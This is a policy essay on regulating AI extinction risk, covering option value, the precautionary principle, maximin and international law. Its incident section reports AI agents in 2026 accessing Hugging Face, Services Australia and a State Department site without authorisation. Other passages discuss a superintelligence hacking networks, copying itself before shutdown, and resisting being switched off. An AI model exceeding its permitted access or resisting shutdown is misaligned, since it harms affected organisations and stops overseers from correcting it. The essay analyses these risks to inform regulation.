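Steven Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer is a shorter version of the same argument. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave another version in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

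Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

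The argument is meant to show that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the other four checkpoints, which come after it exists. They have little confidence in those four. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion might make money on the financial markets, talk people into helping it, hack into military networks that nobody had given it access to, and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

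Richards and his co-authors anticipated the point about persuasion. They sensibly recommend fighting the scams and disinformation that people already face, but learning to spot a fraudulent email may be poor preparation for something much cleverer than a fraudster. Their answer on factories is better, because however persuasive a superintelligence was, people would still need years to build it a self-sufficient economy, and somebody might notice. Swoboda and colleagues are rather quick to infer great physical power from great intelligence.

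They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if developers recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and everyone then agrees to stop. Models have already shown abilities that their makers did not predict. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that people *could* intervene. Whether anyone would depends partly on who has the authority to stop a project and whether they can find out about it. A law can provide both the authority and the information, so the checkpoints argument is a poor reason for legislators not to act.

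### What waiting is worth

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma with most new technologies. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, describes the same problem for AI without naming Collingridge. Laws that come too early may discourage discoveries, but if lawmakers wait too long, the industry may already have done harm and created new billionaires ready to capture the regulators.

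Economists call what people gain by postponing a costly choice until they know more the option value of waiting. For example, suppose that acting now costs 10 and removes the danger completely. A catastrophe that nobody prevents costs 1,000, and the danger is real with a probability of 5 per cent. If lawmakers wait and a warning comes in time, they can still remove the danger for 10. Otherwise it is too late. If *w* is the chance that a real danger gives a timely warning, the expected cost of waiting is

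0.05 × [10*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*)] = 50 − 49.5*w*.

Waiting is better than acting now if its average cost is less than 10, so *w*, the probability of a warning, must be above 40 ÷ 49.5, or about 81 per cent. If a warning is certain, waiting costs 0.5 on average and the option to wait is worth 9.5. If there will be no warning, waiting costs 50 on average, five times as much as acting now.

Each half of Collingridge's dilemma changes the threshold. If lawmakers know so little today that an early law would remove only half the danger, acting now costs 35 in all (10 for the law and 25 for the remaining danger), and waiting is better whenever *w* is above about 30 per cent. But if the technology becomes so entrenched that late action costs 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 81 to 89 per cent. The threshold also rises with the probability of the danger, from 51 per cent when that probability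 is 2 per cent to 91 per cent when it is 10 per cent. If the probability is 1 per cent, waiting is better as long as there is any chance of a warning.

Two people who agree that the danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real may still disagree about acting now, because one trusts warning signs and the other does not. Warning signs are also less reliable than they seem, because a sign has to appear, someone has to recognise it, the government has to act in time, and the action has to work. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 66 per cent. To raise that to 81 per cent, each step would need a chance of about 95 per cent.

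Option value can also be a reason to act now. LawAI, a legal research institute, promotes an essay on "radical optionality", which holds that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep options open. A government with no staff who understand AI and no right to see a company's test results cannot respond quickly to a warning. To have the option of acting later, it would have to start hiring those staff and securing that access now.

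### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, repeatedly accessed real computer systems without authorisation while companies were testing or training them. These incidents did not come close to causing human extinction, but they are a partial test of how well people notice and respond to warning signs.

On 16 July the company Hugging Face publicly disclosed that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

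It took longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained access in June to data from the government agency Services Australia and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying a Guardian report, says that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government only in mid-September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the privacy consequences as minor.

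Anthropic's most embarrassing case was harmless. In May and August, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

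People noticed these incidents, as Schmidt predicted, though sometimes weeks or months late. We can't determine from the record what share of all incidents they noticed, because it doesn't include the ones nobody has found. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account that puts the industry-wide total in the tens of thousands.

The first substantial response was voluntary. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September OpenAI paused training again until it was confident that it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*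 (2026). Companies that ignored the 2023 request for a pause did stop some work once their own systems had misbehaved, but they chose what to stop and when to start again.

OpenAI notified the European Union about the Hugging Face attack, but it is not clear that the law required it to. According to Maarten Herbosch's analysis in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" seems to cover property damage only when the property is physical. The European Commission reads the reporting duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind the courts. The Act may also not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the model chiefly responsible for the attack. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages.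 GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Governments reacted within months, though mostly with inquiries and proposals. In October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the practices federal agencies published that month were voluntary. Australia promised a new regulator and agreed to consider mandatory reporting. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack and at least 80 other cyber incidents (Grande 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). Two days later the state published recommendations for new safety laws (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). At the end of November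 companies were still deciding "how, when, and what to report", according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026).

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March, before any of these incidents. But companies do not have to report under it until January 2027, which is too late for the warnings of 2026.

Supporters of waiting can fairly say that the warnings came long before any catastrophe and that companies and governments took them seriously. A response at this speed might be enough for a danger that takes years to develop, but it would be far too slow for the abrupt catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis. The incidents are also weak evidence of whether a more capable system would show such clear warning signs.

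### Whether existing law is enough

Waiting would be less risky if existing law were already adequate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which offers "a defense of doing less", argues that the common law, which judges develop case by case, can govern any new technology because its principles are general, while special statutes protect established companies and soon become outdated.

This approach is reasonable for injuries that leave someone to sue, but it cannot work for extinction, because judges would have no first case to learn from. Even the incidents of 2026 fit existing law awkwardly. LawAI thinks prosecutors could try using the federal anti-hacking law, but courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent because the law was written for human intruders. LawAI wants Congress to extend that law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through their agents.

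Salib and Goldstein expect the gap to become much wider. Most new proposals aim to stop malicious people from misusing AI. Salib and Goldstein welcome these proposals, but companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most or all tasks. Such a system could cause a catastrophe without a human intermediary, so a law aimed at human criminals would not address it.

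Threatening the system itself with punishment would not help either. If its goals conflict with ours, it already expects us to turn it off or reprogram it, which would defeat its goals entirely, so a further penalty would not deter it. It therefore has reason to resist, and because we expect it to resist, we have more reason to turn it off first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A legal right not to be switched off would not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it.

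Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for injury. A system could then, for example, give humans a cure for a disease in return for computing power. As long as continued trade was worth more to it than winning a conflict with humans, it would have a reason to keep the peace. It would also have property that a court could take away.

Their diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy. They admit that no court could enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, so the remedy works only while people still have something worth buying. They also admit that the rights might help a hostile system gain power, though they think this is less likely than it seems. A simpler answer is to put duties on the companies before AGI exists, since companies already have money to lose and respond to penalties.

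### Laws that gather evidence or take effect later

Lawmakers can also make a timely warning more likely while they wait. In the worked example, waiting costs 20.3 if the chance of a timely warning is 60 per cent. A reporting duty that costs 1 and raises that chance to 90 per cent would reduce the total to 6.45, which is less than the cost of acting now. The duty would break even if it raised the chance by just over two percentage points.

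Even some sceptics of regulation support reporting duties. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, approves of those in California's SB 53 because there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous behaviour, and reports can give policymakers the information they need to write better rules later.

But reporting duties have to cover the right events. LawAI objects that California requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, by which point the report comes too late to be a good warning. It recommends that they report whenever a model escapes their controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no harm follows. It also recommends that they report near misses and that the state have the power to investigate. For Europe, Herbosch suggests shielding companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do.

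A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. According to Infobae, New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. If a similar duty had covered the Australian intrusion, the government would have heard about it in August instead of mid-September, but still not in June. LawAI therefore wants to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

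A conditional law goes further, because it settles the response in advance. Skladany proposes that legislators pass rules now that take effect when AI reaches a stated capability or has a stated effect on society. Laboratories already use AI to propose new biological agents, which scientists then make and test. A conditional law could, for example, let laboratories automate this work up to a certain point and forbid further automation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made voluntary promises of this "if-then" kind, but Skladany points out that these do not cover every laboratory, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is sufficient.

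The main advantage of a conditional law is that it takes effect unless legislators repeal it, so a deadlocked legislature no longer means no rule. This removes one of the four steps above, the need for the government to act in time. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, removing one raises the chance of a successful response from 66 to 73 per cent, which is still below the 81 per cent at which waiting beats acting now.

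Someone also has to decide when the condition is met. Computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger. A capability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon is closer to what lawmakers care about, but the company that wants to sell the model usually runs the tests for it. Lawmakers could give the testing to an independent body and let officials update the triggers as the technology changes. But a later legislature could still suspend the law just before it applied, much as the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses.

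## The precautionary principle applied to AI

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm. It is meant for lawmakers who cannot compare acting now with waiting, because they don't know how likely the danger is to be real or how likely a warning is to come in time. Supporters often cite asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded such dangers until someone had proved that the substance caused the disease, by which time it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

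### Weak, moderate and strong forms

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on the philosopher Neil Manson's finding that every version of the principle has three parts. The damage condition specifies which harms count. The knowledge condition specifies how much evidence must connect an activity to the harm. The remedy specifies what people should then do, which can be anything from research to a ban. Changing any part produces a very different rule.

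| Form | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Moderate (European Union courts) | Harm to health, safety or the environment | Scientific evidence of a risk, even if inconclusive | Restrict the activity in proportion to the risk |
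| Strong (Manson's "catastrophe principle") | Catastrophe | Mere possibility | Prevent it, if necessary with a ban |

The precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment, demands very little. It says that a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". As Turner and Hartzell point out, a government that does nothing still complies if it gives some other reason. A legislator who opposes an AI safety bill violates the principle by citing unsettled science, but not by objecting that the bill would cost too much.

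The European Union's treaties name the precautionary principle without defining it, so judges have had to define it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) collects many of the rulings. Authorities may restrict a product when studies of its risks are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, provided the restriction is objective and does not discriminate. But in 2002, in a case about an antibiotic in animal feed, a lower EU court ruled that officials cannot base precautions on a purely hypothetical risk. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice went beyond permitting precautions and held that legislators had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about potential risks. European law therefore requires more action than the Rio Declaration and more evidence than the catastrophe principle.

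Some versions also shift the burden of proof. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, agreed by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, places it on whoever proposes an activity. An AI developer would then have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. Critics have taken this to mean absolute proof, which nobody could provide, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception because developers would have to prove safety only to a chosen standard. Shifting the burden also gives companies a reason to study the safety of their products, whereas a company that can sell anything not yet proven dangerous may prefer not to investigate.

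### Dangers on both sides

The best-known objection is that precautions carry risks too. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that the precautionary principle might draw attention to neglected problems, but argues that applying it to every risk would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". Applied to AI, a strong version of the principle forbids releasing a powerful model, because the model might escape human control. It also forbids banning the model, because scientists might then fail to find a drug against the next pandemic, or a less careful country might build the model first.

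Manson made a similar point by comparing the catastrophe principle to Pascal's argument for believing in God. Pascal recommended Christian belief as a precaution against eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of fear and rewards those who follow the evidence. If mere possibility justifies a precaution, it also justifies the opposite one.

This argument defeats the catastrophe principle, but not weaker forms of the precautionary principle. If lawmakers need some evidence before they act, they can disregard many of the imagined disasters. It is much easier to explain how a ban could lead to catastrophe, by leaving a careless rival in the lead, than how a duty to report accidents could.

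Turner and Hartzell raise a more practical difficulty. "Precaution" can mean abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, or repairing it afterwards. For AI, these might mean not building a system, testing it for dangerous behaviour, keeping it away from power grids, and setting up a compensation fund. The fund would be useless after extinction, but the principle does not tell a lawmaker how to choose among the other three. Choosing the most effective precaution also requires some understanding of what causes the harm, which people lack when they turn to the principle. A lawmaker who does not know how an AI system might escape is unlikely to know which safeguard would stop it.

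### Peterson's charge of incoherence

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to have proved that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out his argument and then rejects it. Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger precaution. His minimal version of the principle says that people should prefer the act less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, provided that the two acts' fatal outcomes are equally bad, their likelihood is not negligible, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. This version requires no numerical probabilities, only a judgement about which act is more dangerous.

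Peterson then adds three requirements of rational choice. People should rank their options completely and consistently. They should not prefer one act to another that is at least as good whatever happens. And they should accept trade-offs, so that if a good outcome becomes less likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. He proves that no one can satisfy all three and the precautionary principle at once.

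In a simplified example, suppose a law makes finding a cure for cancer soon less likely, but also makes extinction less likely. Under the trade-off requirement, some reduction in the risk of extinction exactly balances the lost chance of a cure, so a lawmaker should be indifferent between passing the law and rejecting it. Under the precautionary principle, she should prefer to pass it if the reduction is large enough, but she cannot both prefer to pass it and be indifferent.

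Boyer-Kassem rejects the trade-off requirement. He argues that the whole idea of precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit justifies risking them. He also objects that Peterson's proof assumes people can list every possible outcome, although other writers think precaution matters most when people cannot. For example, nobody who approved the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer foresaw that damage. He also observes that Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. It could therefore prefer a policy with ten separate routes to extinction, each with a 2 per cent chance, to one with a single route and a 10 per cent chance.

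These replies save the principle from contradiction, but the first requires refusing all trade-offs. Someone who does so has to give up the cure whenever that would reduce the risk of extinction by an amount that counts as large enough, however many people the cure would save. Most people accept trade-offs with their own lives, such as a small risk of death when they drive somewhere for pleasure. Peterson's proof shows that a lawmaker cannot apply a strict precautionary rule and also weigh benefits against the danger, but it does not show that caution is irrational.

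### Working through maximin

The simplest precautionary rule is maximin, which selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a legislature can restrict advanced AI or allow it, but does not know whether AI is dangerous or safe. In the table, 0 represents life as it is now, 100 the benefits of safe AI without restrictions, and −1,000 human extinction. The last two rows use different assumptions about the effects of restriction.

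| Policy | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Restrict, and miss a cure | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Restrict, while a careless rival may continue | 10 or −1,000 | 10 | −1,000 |

In the simple case, maximin favours restriction because its worst result, 10, is better than the worst result of allowing AI, −1,000. The probability of danger makes no difference. A lawmaker who compared expected values would allow AI if the chance of danger were below about 8 per cent, but one who followed maximin would restrict it even if the chance were one in a billion. She would also restrict it if the worst result of allowing AI were 9, giving up a possible gain of 90 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This is why few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision.

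Now suppose restriction also leads to disaster. In the third row, a pandemic kills hundreds of millions of people because nobody finds the drug that unrestricted AI would have found. Maximin still favours restriction, since −300 is better than −1,000. But if the pandemic killed everyone, restriction would score −1,000 in both columns, and allowing AI would be at least as good in either case.

The rival is a harder problem for maximin. If another country might build the dangerous system anyway, extinction is the worst outcome of both restricting AI and allowing it, so the two policies tie under maximin, even if restriction would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. And if the lawmaker thought that permanent rule by the rival would be worse than extinction, maximin would require her to allow AI, no matter how unlikely the rival was to win.

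Another rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same circumstances. In the simple case, restriction has a maximum regret of 90, which occurs if AI turns out to be safe, while allowing AI has a maximum regret of 1,010. The rule selects the policy with the smaller maximum, so it also favours restriction. But if safe AI were worth more than 1,020, minimax regret would favour allowing it, whereas maximin would favour restriction however large the benefit.

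### Tokson's case for regulation

Tokson uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, to argue that governments should regulate AI now. He thinks policymakers should follow this rule when a new technology creates a non-trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the costs and benefits. He concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and he calls California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

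The conclusion does not follow from maximin. Even if developers had taken every precaution in SB 1047, a model could still have escaped control. Extinction would have been the worst case with or without the bill, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the bill. To improve the worst case, a law would have to make extinction from AI impossible, and no proposed law does that. Tokson also says that regulation might be unjustified if officials thought the lost innovation outweighed the harm from AI, which is sensible but inconsistent with maximin.

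Tokson's case would be stronger if it relied on Peterson's minimal version of the precautionary principle instead of maximin. Peterson devised this version to attack the principle, but his version requires only a judgement that extinction is sufficiently more likely without the law than with it. Tokson could make that judgement without claiming to know either probability.

Another possibility is to give the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better defended on the ground that people may reasonably want to avoid risk than on the ground that they dislike unknown probabilities. For example, a cautious lawmaker might square the probability of the good outcome, so that a 90 per cent chance that AI is safe counts as only 81 per cent. In the simple case above, she would allow AI only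 if the chance of danger were below about 4 per cent, half the 8 per cent limit for someone who compares expected values. Unlike a follower of maximin, she would still respond to evidence that the danger was small. The drawback is that she would need at least a rough range of probabilities.

### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule and tries to say when it is a good one. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds a fourth of his own, about realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them:

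1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Extinction from AI plainly meets the third condition if it meets the fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor's attack on forecasts of extinction is awkward for them because, if the probabilities really are unknowable, it helps to establish the first of the conditions under which a lawmaker should concentrate on the worst case.

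The second condition is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might not mind waiting twenty years for AI's possible benefits, but a person dying of a disease that AI might help cure would mind a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction meets the condition more easily on that reading, but the dying patient may still ask why people who are willing to wait should decide for her. The condition also assumes that restricting AI guarantees a tolerable minimum, which it does not if a careless rival may continue developing it.

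Some philosophers doubt that any single rule captures what careful people do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner with examples from navigation, where people use various precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. The same may be true of AI, where staged releases, outside testing and plans for shutting a system down are different kinds of precaution.

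Sunstein also proposed a test for when precaution makes sense. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he called it the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and applied it to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He thought a large margin of safety was reasonable in such cases, and that regulators should achieve it by the cheapest means. Cost-benefit analysis would also require the safety to be worth its cost. Druzin and colleagues use this passage well against McGinnis, who cites the same book to argue against regulation.

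Sunstein's later work is less favorable to regulation. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it will probably make people worse off. He finds it attractive in four situations: when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, when it is improbable but so bad that preventing it is worth the expected cost, when the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, and when regulators face deep (Knightian) uncertainty.

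In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend prevention anyway, so maximin adds nothing. It makes a difference mainly in the last. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein suggests that AI may be an example of the last situation. But in *Maximin* he also warns about restricting a technology that offers a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit, which he treats as the mirror image of a worst case. Many people expect AI to carry both possibilities, so his conditions alone do not settle what a government should do.

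### How plausible a danger must be

If no minimum plausibility were required, anyone could stop a technology by inventing a disaster, as the German judges observed in the Large Hadron Collider case. One solution is to ignore any danger below a certain probability. Regulators do this with ordinary risks, and Boyer-Kassem notes that the practice is fairly well accepted in discussions of precaution. But a threshold works badly when nobody knows the probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this objection to proposals that people take precautions to protect an AI system once it has a significant probability of being sentient. If we cannot tell whether a system meets the threshold, we cannot be confident that we are applying the rule correctly. A probability threshold for extinction risk would have the same defect.

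Under the bioethicist David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. They judge plausibility on scientific grounds, such as whether a hypothesis agrees with what is already known, whether it has precedents or good analogies, and how precise it is. A threat can be plausible in this sense and still be extremely unlikely.

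The fear that people will lose control of an AI system does fairly well on this test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone telling them to, and researchers can describe why a system with the wrong goals would resist being turned off. The later steps, from one escaped system to everyone's death, have no precedent and are described in much less detail. Someone could reasonably call the whole scenario plausible only if they let strong evidence for the first steps make up for weak evidence for the last.

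Asking for more evidence would exclude more fantasies. But Turner and Hartzell point out that if lawmakers may act only on strong evidence of harm, the principle no longer applies to uncertain dangers, which it exists to address.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a less arbitrary way to set the standard of evidence. Lawmakers first decide how much safety they want, then adopt the least demanding standard that does not produce contradictory advice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Steel also requires precautions to be proportionate. The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it, and lawmakers should choose the cheapest precaution that meets this condition.

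Suppose the rule is that governments should restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Advanced AI meets this condition, so the rule supports a ban. But if one country bans AI while a less careful one continues, that could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, so the rule also counts against a ban by one country alone. A treaty that bound the other country would remove this inconsistency, but not the worry about missing a cure that AI could have helped find. Safety testing is easier to justify under the rule, because it is hard to find a plausible way for testing to cause a catastrophe.

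This is the best of the repairs because it answers Sunstein's objection without requiring a probability. It still leaves lawmakers with a hard choice. Testing may be consistent and cheap, but it may not provide the level of safety they chose at the start. If only a ban would provide it, they have to accept less safety or show that the dangers of a ban are less plausible than the danger from AI. The economist Alan Randall thinks lawmakers need less evidence to justify a remedy that will itself produce evidence. This favours starting with modest measures such as testing and reporting duties, which would produce evidence.

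### The objection to general rules

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to how governments have applied precaution to AI. It argues that existing rules suit an older kind of AI, which finds patterns in large sets of data. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts applications by their expected risk and imposes duties to match. The paper argues that large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude come from a different kind of computing, and that a framework designed for the older systems will not manage their risks well. It recommends separate rules for specific applications instead of one general law. It also repeats the familiar worries that precaution distorts priorities, protects established industries and stifles innovation.

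AI systems are indeed hard to classify. The same language model can write a poem, screen job applicants and find flaws in software, so officials cannot predict everything people will do with it. But this is as much a problem for rules about particular applications as for the AI Act's categories. Rules for medical chatbots and hiring software would deal with many documented harms, but they would not cover a system that escaped from its developer before anyone had put it to use. If the danger comes from a model's general abilities, someone has to examine the model itself.

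### Whether international law requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, make the most ambitious legal argument for precaution about AI. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they argue, it obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk even though experts disagree about whether the risk exists.

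There is a good deal of evidence that states accept precaution in some areas. Treaties on climate change, marine pollution, biodiversity and toxic chemicals include it. A World Trade Organization agreement lets countries adopt provisional food-safety measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle should extend to AI because its purpose was always to protect people. The Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns.

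However, their own footnotes cite strong authority on the other side. In a 1998 dispute about hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated outside environmental law. In 2006 a panel in a dispute over genetically modified crops found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a duty of precaution for the environment, wrote in 2007 that general international law did not extend that duty to other fields. The International Court of Justice did describe precaution as a guide to interpreting states' duties in an advisory opinion of July 2025, but that opinion was about climate change.

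Druzin and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say they have established that the principle applies to AI. Governments that agreed to take precautions for fish stocks and the ozone layer did not thereby agree to take them for software. International law is even less likely to require AI developers to prove their products safe. Druzin and colleagues also favour this reading, but they admit that it lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

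It is easier to defend the more modest reading that precaution may permit states to act even where it does not oblige them to. In the dispute over hormones, the appeal body accepted that governments may in good faith rely on a minority opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio surely qualify, so their warnings could help a country defend restrictions on dangerous AI models if a trading partner complained, although the country would still have to comply with the rest of trade law.

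The right to life is a more promising source of a duty, because most states have signed treaties that protect it and international bodies hear complaints under them. These treaties bind governments, not companies, but they require governments to protect people from private companies and from dangers that cross their borders. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. It expressly endorses a precautionary approach, though for environmental dangers.

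It is doubtful that the precautionary principle covers a threat as uncertain as extinction from AI. In cases about protecting particular people from violence, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues argue that the courts are less strict about dangerous activities that threaten the public at large, citing a case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul. But that danger was well understood, since experts had warned of a methane explosion about two years before one killed 39 people in 1993.

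Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered harm that rising seas could cause in 10 to 15 years. The case shows that the Committee can examine a threat that is not imminent. But in 2022 the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It upheld their complaint on other grounds, including their right to their culture. A government accused of neglecting the risks of AI could also argue that it still had time to act.

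Enforcement would be difficult in the countries that matter most. The United States has ratified the treaty the Committee monitors but does not let individuals bring complaints to the Committee, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Neither country is subject to the European court.

Even where the duty applies, the European court lets states choose among suitable means of fulfilling it, though it has required them to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form AI regulation should take. A government could plausibly claim to have met its duty under the right to life without banning anything if it had studied the danger, required developers to test their models and given officials the power to stop an unsafe project.

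## Weighing speculative harms against documented ones

A government that accepts a duty to protect people from extinction still has to decide how much money and official time to spend on it. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend a method that companies use for very different kinds of risk. Managers place each risk on a grid by how likely it is and how much damage it would do, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact.

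The grid makes people specify what they disagree about. A critic might accept that extinction is possible and still want to tolerate the risk for now, because regulators have limited attention. But regulators can't set a budget from the grid alone, since it leaves out what it would cost to reduce each risk. Some critics will probably refuse to use it. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Others regard the choice of which risks to list as political, and they have a point, since whoever draws the grid decides whether to list bias as one risk or ten.

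### Reasons to put documented harms first

The evidence for documented harms is better, but it is easy to count this advantage twice. A lawmaker does so if she gives less weight to a programme against catastrophe because she doubts its assumptions, then reduces the weight again because the evidence is weak. Good evidence has the separate benefit of letting her correct mistakes. She can see after a year whether a programme against wrongful arrests has worked, and change it if it hasn't. This is harder with a programme against extinction, because it will seem to have worked in any year without a catastrophe, whether or not it did.

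People also know more about how to remedy documented harms than speculative ones, though perhaps less than critics suggest. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that using algorithms to sort people by historical data inherently leads to discrimination. That is probably too strong, because a lender can test its software on different groups and adjust it. But a regulator who knows that a system is biased may still not know how to make it fair. And some precautions against catastrophe are ordinary, such as protecting a powerful model from theft.

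Documented harms often fall on people who already have less, and many philosophers think helping the worse off should count for more. How much this affects the comparison depends on who would die in the catastrophe, as the example below shows.

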